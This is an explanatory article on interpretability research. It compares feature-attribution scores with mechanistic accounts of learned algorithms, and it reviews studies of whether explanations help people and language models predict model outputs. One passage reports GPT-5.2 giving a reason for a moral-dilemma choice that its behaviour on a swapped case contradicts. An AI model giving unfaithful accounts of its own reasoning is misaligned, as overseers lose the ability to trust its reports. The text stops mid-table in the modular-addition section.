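# From Explaining Single Predictions to Explaining Learned Algorithms, and What This Lets Us Predict

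## Explaining one prediction and explaining a learned algorithm

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. For much of the 2010s, researchers usually explained a single output with a set of scores, which showed how much each pixel or word pushed the classifier towards an answer such as "dog". Since about 2020, a growing part of the field has tried to explain the procedure a network uses for a whole class of problems. The main reason researchers give for this change is that someone who knows the procedure should be able to predict what the network will do with an input it has never been given.

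### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network runs the same calculation on every input. Its developers wrote the training procedure but not the calculation it produced, and they mostly do not know how that calculation works.

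Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe everything that follows as a series of additions to that running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In each layer two kinds of component read the vector and write to it:

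new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of its weights determine where the information comes from, and others determine what the head copies. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives an example in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A head matches the second "Aunt" with the first and copies forward the word that followed the first one, "Sally".

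Researchers can also reach into this calculation while it runs. An intervention changes an internal value to see what that value causes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe one with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The experimenter saves an internal value from the Italian run and puts it in place of the matching value in the French run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that value carried information about the country. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution, for example by fixing it at zero or at its average over many inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the size of the effect as a difference. If m is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris", and z is the internal value, then

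effect of z = m(with z left alone) − m(with z set to another value)

Experiments of this kind let researchers identify a circuit, the subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one task. A mechanistic account also describes the steps of the learned algorithm and which parts carry out each one.

Researchers can check such an account for faithfulness or for simulatability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the account matches what the network computes. Researchers usually test it by intervention, for example by removing an attention head that, if the account is right, should stop the model from getting a particular answer right. Simulatability is the degree to which a person or program given the account can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. An account that passes one test may still fail the other. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann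 and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability papers often predict the effects of interventions but rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs.

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, f(a, b) = max(a, b), and someone who cannot see the code wants to know why f(3, 7) is 7. A standard tool is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. At (3, 7) the gradient is (0, 1), so a small change to b changes the output by the same amount and a small change to a has no effect. The gradient is a simple feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score. Here it is a correct local explanation, meaning that it holds for this input and others very near it.

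For the input (9, 7), the output is 9 and the gradient is (1, 0). Someone who had concluded from the original score that only b matters would predict 7. The original score was correct for its own input but did not apply to this one. The score also doesn't show how far it applies. At (6.9, 7) the gradient is again (0, 1), but a small increase in a would change it to (1, 0). Someone who knows the rule "return the larger" can predict the output for any pair, including untried ones.

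Nobody writes down the rule a trained network follows, so researchers have to find it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then analysed the weights and found an algorithm with only two steps. First, the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their position in the sequence. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 31 gets about 3.4 times as much as 30. Second, the head copies whatever it attends to to the output. Given 12, 50, 8 and 31, the 50 gets practically all the attention and the network answers 50. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

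The rule "return the larger" gives the right answers, but the mechanistic account also suggests where the network might miss them. Gross and colleagues found that copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, where the head may raise another number's logit more than that of the number it attends to. When numbers are drawn evenly, all four fall in that range in only about 0.01 per cent of sequences, so this weakness barely affects the accuracy figure.

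The short account is also less reliable when the largest numbers are close, as in 31, 30, 30, 30. By the ratio above, the 31 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 30s share the other 47. On the average figures that Gross and colleagues report, this puts 31 ahead by about 1.5 logits. But the network also has a direct route from the last number to the output, with entries around 2.5 in size. The account treats this route as negligible, which is right for most sequences, but here it could outweigh the lead of 31, so the short account is not enough to determine the answer.

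### Coverage and content

Explanations of a network's behavior differ in coverage and in content. An explanation can cover a single input or a whole class of inputs, and it can describe which parts of the input mattered or which steps the network took. Any combination is possible, but people discussing the move from attribution to algorithms often treat these two differences as one.

| | Which parts of the input mattered | Which internal steps produced the output |
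|---|---|---|
| **One input** | Attribution scores for one output. For (3, 7): b matters, a does not. | A circuit traced for one query. For (3, 7): the head put nearly all its attention on the 7 and copied it. |
| **A whole class** | Importance scores averaged over a data set. For max: a and b matter equally. | A circuit or full algorithm for a task. For max: attend more to larger numbers, and copy. |

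An explanation can cover a model's behaviour on all inputs without showing the steps the model follows. SHAP, a widely used attribution method that scores input features by trying out combinations of them, can explain a single decision or, as Sawant and Krejčí note, a model's overall behaviour. But global scores can be identical for different functions. Averaged over all pairs, the gradient of max is (½, ½), and so is the gradient of the function that returns the mean of a and b. A reader could not tell the two functions apart from these scores, even though for (3, 7) max returns 7 and the mean function returns 5.

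An explanation can also describe a model's steps without covering a range of inputs. Barez and colleagues distinguish research on the circuit behind a capability, which researchers define by a data set of queries that exercise it, from research on the circuit behind the model's answer to one query. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features combine to produce one output, belong to the single-query group. They can describe the steps in great detail, but a graph alone does not show whether the same steps occur on the next prompt.

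The argument about untested inputs concerns the bottom-right cell of the table. Much of the enthusiasm for mechanistic work comes from what that cell describes, but much of the work belongs in the cell above it.

### How the question changed

Sharkey and colleagues divide the history into three threads. In the earliest, researchers built models that people could read directly, such as decision trees and linear models, and used attribution methods to describe how these responded to inputs and training data. When large nonlinear networks became dominant in the 2010s, researchers could no longer read their models directly, and their main question became: "Why did my model make this particular decision?" To answer it, they developed many local attribution methods, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and SHAP.

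The remaining thread developed around networks such as the image classifier Inception and the language model GPT-3, which could handle far more varied inputs than earlier models. Researchers began to ask how a model solved a general class of problems. At first they studied what individual components did across many decisions, for example by generating images that activate a given neuron. Later they studied circuits and patterns of information flow between components. Sharkey and colleagues reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for this thread, and trace it to the deep learning hypothesis that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation across many inputs.

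Some methods that look inside the model came between scores and circuits. Sawant and Krejčí describe two of them, probes and attention maps. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal values to see whether information such as a word's part of speech can be recovered from them. Attention maps show where attention heads attend. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it.

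Researchers were trying to recover the algorithms that networks learn before LIME and SHAP existed, so the field's progress from inputs to algorithms was not entirely steady. Mueller and colleagues argue that the first mechanistic study was arguably the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and others that popularised backpropagation, still the standard way of training networks, because Rumelhart's team inspected every weight and activation to see what rule the network had learned. Researchers continued to extract rules and decision trees from networks through the 1990s, but they gave up because the networks grew too large for the extracted rules to be readable. Since then, mostly the tools have changed, especially with the use of interventions.

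### From algorithm to prediction

A network runs the same weights on every input. The procedure those weights carry out takes the input as a variable, like a and b in max(a, b), so someone who knows the procedure can predict the output for a new input by following the steps. A feature attribution doesn't allow this because it is computed for one specific input.

Some researchers include prediction in their definitions. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Mueller and colleagues treat "algorithm" as essentially equivalent to a complete causal graph of how a model will generalise.

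A model uses the same weights for every input, but those weights can hold several procedures, and the input may determine which one the model uses. A human description of a procedure also leaves things out. To predict the model's output on a new input, the description must cover the mechanism that input engages, omit nothing that would change the result, and be simpler to run than the model.

A new input can fail to engage the same mechanism for trivial reasons. The max networks have four input positions and 64 number tokens. "Return the larger" also applies to five numbers, or to 64 and 70, but the network has no position for a fifth number and no tokens for 64 or 70. The more interesting failures are less visible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates them with a test from developmental and animal psychology. A child sees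 two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the relation within one pair (same or different) matches the relation within the other. Suppose the child succeeds with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. A natural hypothesis is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two verdicts. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the arrows only have to enter the existing procedure where the faces did. If the child fails, whatever internal state stood for "same" covered only sameness within some limited domain.

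The same holds for networks, but showing that a network carries out an algorithm also requires a mapping from the network's internal values to the algorithm's steps. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Such a match is useless for prediction, because a mapping so unrelated to how the network works may not hold for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that prediction requires mappings native to the system. Encouragingly, rotating the space of internal values was enough to reveal the algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task.

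Even a sound mapping covers only the procedures that were active on the inputs examined. Li and colleagues trained small models to classify bracket strings and found that some applied a crude shortcut to unfamiliar strings but not to familiar ones. An observer who saw only the answers for familiar strings could not have detected the shortcut.

Every readable account of a network leaves something out, and these omissions are a separate danger. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how simplifying a model changes its predictions. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. Then they simplified the attention step in ways that interpretability researchers commonly use, and compared the simplified model with the original. One version kept only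 the few directions that account for most of the variation in the values that steer attention. With as few as four directions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Another version forced the attention head to attend to a single earlier bracket. It matched the original until the nesting went deeper than in training, where it did slightly better. So a simplified account can make a network look worse or better than it is, and checking the account only on data like the training set would not reveal either error.

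In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered a transformer that decides whether simple logical formulas have a solution, and proposed axioms that a human-readable program must meet to count as an account of such a network. They call agreement on every input "much too strong in practice" and instead require the program and network to agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution, both in the final output and at the intermediate steps. They check each step on its own and also the steps in sequence, because errors can compound. If ten steps each match the network on 99 per cent of inputs, together they could be wrong on as many as 10 per cent. The standard is sensible, but its guarantee covers only the stated distribution, and forecasts would be most useful outside it.

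The account must be simpler than the model, and so leave something out, because a perfect copy would include every mechanism and using it would amount to running the model. Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off in the max networks by using their account to prove lower bounds on accuracy and counting the arithmetic operations each proof needs. Brute force, which means running a network on all 16.8 million sequences, certifies the full 99.92 per cent. It takes about 2^47 operations and requires no understanding of the network. A proof that uses the division of the network into attending, copying and the direct route needs about 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees 95 per cent. Proofs that use more of the account need as few as around 2^21 operations, and the best of them guarantees about 70 per cent.

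The explanation treats small irregularities in the network's weights as noise. These irregularities weaken the guarantee, because anyone proving it has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Someone forecasting what the same network will do can assume that the noise will mostly cancel out, as it usually does. How safe that assumption is depends on where the input comes from.

### Grades of untested input

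An input is untested if nobody has run the model on it before the prediction is made. Such cases vary widely in difficulty.

The easiest cases to predict are in-distribution inputs, which are held-out examples of the kind already studied. They are a weak test of an explanation. With the max networks, a forecaster who knows nothing about attention or copying, and always predicts that the network will return the true maximum, will be right 99.92 per cent of the time. An interpretation can improve on that forecast only in the remaining 0.08 per cent of cases. In general, when a model is nearly always correct, a forecaster can predict it very well just by knowing the task, so an explanation's high score means little unless it is compared with that forecaster's score.

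Predicting behaviour on shifted data, or out-of-distribution inputs, is harder. *Position* (2026), a paper on how a science of AI should treat training, recommends shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the shortcuts that compete with it. If the account describes a real mechanism, its predictions should still hold. The test sets of Friedman and colleagues have roughly this design. They move from familiar bracket patterns to new patterns and then to deeper nesting, which shows at which step an account's predictions fail. For a max network, the obvious shift would be to sequences containing only numbers below 7. The prediction that the network will return the largest number is then much riskier, and the account contains the reason. Such clear cases are uncommon. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) presents forecasting behaviour on new kinds of data from a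 model's internals as promising, but still lists detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

People also build or select inputs to make the model, or the explanation of it, fail. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports a search for the inputs on which a published circuit and the full model disagree most. In one task, the model continues the documentation of a short computer function by naming its next argument. In the worst case found, the arguments are "options, result, context, user, tag, error", and the documentation has already covered "context" and "user", so the next name is "tag". The full model gives "tag" the highest score, but the circuit gives it to "result" when the rest of the network's values are replaced by values from a different input. One such case would barely change an average over many functions, but someone relying on the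 circuit to predict the model's answer here would have been wrong.

Deliberately difficult inputs can also be evidence for an interpretation. One way to validate an interpretation, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is to use it to construct by hand an input that the network gets wrong. The sequence 31, 30, 30, 30 may be such an input for the max networks. Someone who knew only the networks' accuracy would have no particular reason to try it.

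## Do attribution scores help people predict a model?

A feature attribution explains one output, but people often use it to predict others. A rejected loan applicant who learns that income had a large negative score will probably conclude that a higher income would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a research team that scored the eligibility rules of cancer trials and concluded that rules with scores near zero had no effect on the survival results. Both conclusions are predictions about an input other than the one explained, and whether they hold depends on how the method computes its scores.

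### Three ways to compute a score

Suppose a lender's model scores each application by taking the smaller of the applicant's income and savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 7 gets a score of 3. How much did income and savings each contribute to that score?

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them and fits a linear formula to the results. It chooses a constant b and a list of weights β that minimise

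average of (b + β·x′ − f(x′))² + λ‖β‖²

where x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and the λ term keeps the weights small. The weights are the scores. Near this applicant the lender's model simply returns the income, so with a small λ, LIME gives income a weight of about 1 and savings a weight of about 0.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It needs a baseline, which is an input, or more often a sample of training inputs, that represents having no information about this case. Starting from the baseline, SHAP puts in the real feature values one at a time and records how much the output changes when feature j goes in. The score is the average of that change over all possible orders:

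score of j = Σ over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S and j real) − f(only S real) ]

Here p is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that excludes j. Features outside the set keep their baseline values, and if there are several baseline inputs, SHAP averages over them. With a baseline of no income and no savings, adding income first leaves the lender's output at 0, and adding savings then raises it to 3. In the opposite order, adding income produces the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1.5.

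Integrated Gradients also starts from a baseline x′, but moves all the features together in a straight line to the real input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

score of j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 7), income is always the smaller number, so only income affects the output. Income scores 3 and savings 0.

SHAP thus gives savings half the credit and Integrated Gradients gives it none. SHAP's split is a reasonable division of credit, since the applicant would have scored 0 without savings, but it is a poor guide to the effect of more savings, which would leave the score at 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They distinguish attribution, which splits up a single prediction, from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone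 altered a feature. A lender that has to record what contributed to a decision may find such a split useful even if it doesn't help anyone predict the model. But the splits vary a lot between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

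SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that their users often cite as advantages. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

Σ score of j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

In the lender's case, 1.5 + 1.5 and 3 + 0 both equal 3 − 0. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that the definition must include the baseline. If a model returns 5 for every input, no feature has any effect, so every score should be 0 and the scores cannot add up to 5.

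A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), it gives feature j the same score as it would for f_j alone.

These sound like sensible requirements, but completeness ties the score to the total change since the baseline, which may have little to do with what the model does near the input. Take two models with a single feature t:

f(t) = t

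g(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − t

With baseline 0 and input 1, the output of both models goes from 0 to 1. Since there is only one feature, any complete method must give it a score of 1 in both cases. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the slope of g, which is 3 for half the way and −1 for the other half, and gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Yet at t = 1.2 the output of f is 1.2 and the output of g is 0.8. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether increasing t will raise or lower the output.

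### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for almost any question about a model's behaviour near an input. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value. The user sees the attribution scores and nothing else, and may apply any rule to them, including a random one. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of answering correctly over all the rising models, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all the falling ones. For every complete and linear method,

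specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores can still get a total of 1, either by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0), so by this measure the scores don't help.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values beyond the distance δ and the baseline gives some weight to such values. This usually holds, since a typical baseline is the training data or an all-black image. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition if they use ReLU units, which build a function out of straight pieces. Linear models don't meet it, and all the usual methods give the right answer for them.

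The proof generalises what g does between 0 and 0.5. Linearity means we only need to consider the part of the model that depends on feature j, and completeness means the score for that part is its output at the input minus its average over the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the behaviour near the input fixed and change the slope further away, which changes the baseline average and lets them produce any score. A rising model and a falling model can then have identical scores, so no rule applied to the scores can tell them apart.

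SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits how much anyone can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey are therefore mistaken when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a newer result that is closer to their summary, with a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete.

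Defenders of attribution can fairly object that the theorem describes the worst case and does not determine how often the scores mislead in practice. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over every model in the class, including contrived ones that training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by averaging over very simple models, the curves axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for baselines on which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the sign of any complete and linear score gives the wrong direction for the curve at least a quarter of the time. But these curves are also invented, so the result does not establish how often the scores mislead on trained networks.

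### Trained networks

To test those, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard data sets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and the age of abalone) and three of them image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starts and picked 20 test inputs. To see how a network behaved, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and left the others alone. Then they checked whether the attribution scores could be used to tell if raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

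SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients also gave different results with different baselines, and a user couldn't know in advance which baseline to choose. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tables. Every method was near chance on images, though this is perhaps an unfair test, because the features were single pixels and people normally look at whole regions of an attribution map. The results on tables are stronger evidence against these methods, since income and credit history are the kind of features people want to ask about.

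Simpler methods can do better because they don't use a baseline. At t = 1 the gradient of f is 1 and the gradient of g is −1, so the gradient distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change, a user can always tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even then. As with max, though, the gradient doesn't show how small the change must be. The theorem on complete and linear methods does not apply to LIME, which is neither, but LIME too was sometimes no better than chance.

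### Running the model instead

Someone who wants to know what a model does near an input can also just run it there. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen runs, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

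1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 92 per cent after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent. But SHAP also takes a lot of computation. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues computed it from 500 sampled feature sets and 100 baseline inputs.

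For the loan applicant, repeated querying is clearly the better method, because the lender can enter a higher income and see the result. However, querying replaces prediction only where people know which inputs they care about and can try them. It won't reveal a failure that depends on an unusual combination of inputs nobody thought to enter.

### Tests with people

The theorem assumes that the user sees only the scores. Real users also see examples of the model's decisions and know something about the task, so scores that are useless alone might still help them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first human tests that isolated the effect of explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected over 2,100 responses. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from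 film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The test inputs were never among the explained examples, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and would reveal the answer. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students could not do well just by giving the true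 answer.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the model correctly about 71 per cent of the time on the census data and 63 per cent on the reviews. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.25 points on the census data (margin of error about 9 points) and by about 1 point on the reviews. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on accuracy for either data set, although one that compares each input with a stored example added 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests.

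The LIME result is encouraging but not very strong. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and data, and even if none had any effect, the chance of at least one result this significant would be roughly 13 per cent. If the difference between tables and text is real, a likely reason is that every census record has the same features. A student who learns that education has a large weight can use this for the next person, but a weight for the word "funny" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain it.

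The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the answer right. On reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods (4.78) but almost no effect on accuracy. A developer who chooses an explanation method by asking users what they find helpful could easily choose one that doesn't help them predict the model.

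### Rules with a stated range

The inventors of LIME later developed Anchors, a method whose explanations include the range of inputs they cover. Instead of weights, Anchors produces a rule, such as "the review contains the word *bittersweet*", that satisfies

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered copy of the input x and τ is a high probability such as 0.95. If the rule holds for a new input, the user can expect the same output. If it doesn't, the user knows that the explanation does not apply.

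An Anchors rule applies only to inputs that meet its condition, which leaves many inputs uncovered. One of the reviews in Hase and Bansal's test called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as its rule. The altered version contained "teary" and "devoid events" instead, and the model switched to negative. The rule no longer applied, so it gave students no basis for a prediction. LIME did no better here, with weights below 0.04 for all five words it picked out. Overall, Anchors raised students' accuracy by 5 points on the census data and under 2 on the reviews, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Students had to answer every item, which puts a method that covers only some of them at a disadvantage. The probability τ also refers to altered copies of one review, so it doesn't guarantee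 that the rule holds for every review containing "bittersweet".

### Language models as forecasters

More recent studies mostly replace the students with language models, which makes much larger tests possible. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A small language model answered both questions. A second model, the forecaster, saw the first answer and tried to predict the other, with and without an explanation. For some explanations, a method derived from SHAP scored parts of the passage, and a template turned the scores into a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence or word. Other explanations came from the answering model itself. The table shows how much the explanations changed the percentage of answers the forecaster predicted exactly, with Llama-3-8B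 as the answering model.

| Explanation of the first answer | Forecaster: GPT-5-mini | Forecaster: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +0.6 |
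| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The attributed sentence seems to help one forecaster a good deal and the other only slightly. Even the larger gain is hard to interpret. The forecasters, unlike Llama, were not given the passage, so a quoted sentence may have helped partly by supplying some of its text. That can't be the whole explanation, since a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points with GPT-5-mini. Step-by-step reasoning has a similar problem. Llama's reasoning added 24 points to predictions of Llama's own answers, but it also added 18 on average to predictions of the other two models' answers, so most of what it supplied was information about the question rather than about Llama.

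Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that forecasters may hardly need explanations. They used four language models of up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with LIME scores as one of the explanations. For three of the four, explanations improved predictions only slightly. On several data sets, forecasters given only the task description and the class names were right more than 70 per cent of the time. The classifier was wrong on half the test items, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50 per cent. The forecasters must therefore have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40 per cent of its errors, presumably because the same texts were confusing for both.

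One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the forecaster has to learn from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing which real class each label stands for. They made up one that did only this, with no information about how the classifier works, and it beat every genuine concept-based explanation they tested.

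### Models that explain themselves

A language model's account of its own answer can contain a general criterion, which a list of scores cannot. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such accounts from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to one case from the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. To compare models that were unequally easy to predict, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

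normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, is a normalised gain of 20 per cent. Explanations helped for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. But they could also mislead, and in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases all five forecasters got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women. The reason it gave was that it avoided taking active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

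As with Llama's reasoning, much of the benefit was not specific to the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, about nine-tenths of the normalised gain remained. The remaining difference is small but consistent across all five model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

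*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and that single-run tests are unreliable because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect and found that even a forecaster that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent for both models, so randomness accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

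All these gains are for language models that read explanations, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth gave 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's next answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent when they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Strong language models given the same task gained about 15 points on average and weaker ones 30, but they could also decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from answering more often. The volunteers' confidence rose far more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no effect on GPT-4's next answer.

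## A small network that learned modular addition

If knowing a network's algorithm helps with prediction, it should help most when the network is small enough for someone to work out the whole algorithm. The best-known case is a transformer that adds two numbers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered the algorithm from the transformer's weights.

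The network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 90 is 27 because 140 − 113 = 27. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and the network's answer is the number with the highest logit at the equals sign. Each number is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

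The network quickly got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs, as it would if it had memorised a table of sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

### Addition by angles

The algorithm first turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a gets the angle 2πka/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 lie around the circle in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before.

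The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two angles. With w short for 2πk/113, they compute

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so 140 and 27 have the same angle and the network needs no separate step that subtracts 113. The last layer compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every possible answer c:

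cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results:

logit of c = Σ over k of α_k × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where α_k is the weight of frequency k.

For 50 + 90 and c = 27, a + b − c is 113, so every frequency gives a cosine of 1, the maximum. For c = 28, the frequency k = 1 gives 0.998. A network with only this frequency would score 27 barely above 28, and a small error could reverse the order. With k = 40, the cosine for 28 drops to about −0.61, but 75 and 92 both get 0.998. Because 113 is prime, the numbers fill all 113 places on the circle whatever k is, so every frequency has two such near misses. The network needs several frequencies because the near misses are different for each one.

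The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the cosine at each frequency for the right answer and three wrong ones, with totals that weight all five equally.

| Frequency k | c = 27 (right) | c = 28 | c = 35 | c = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
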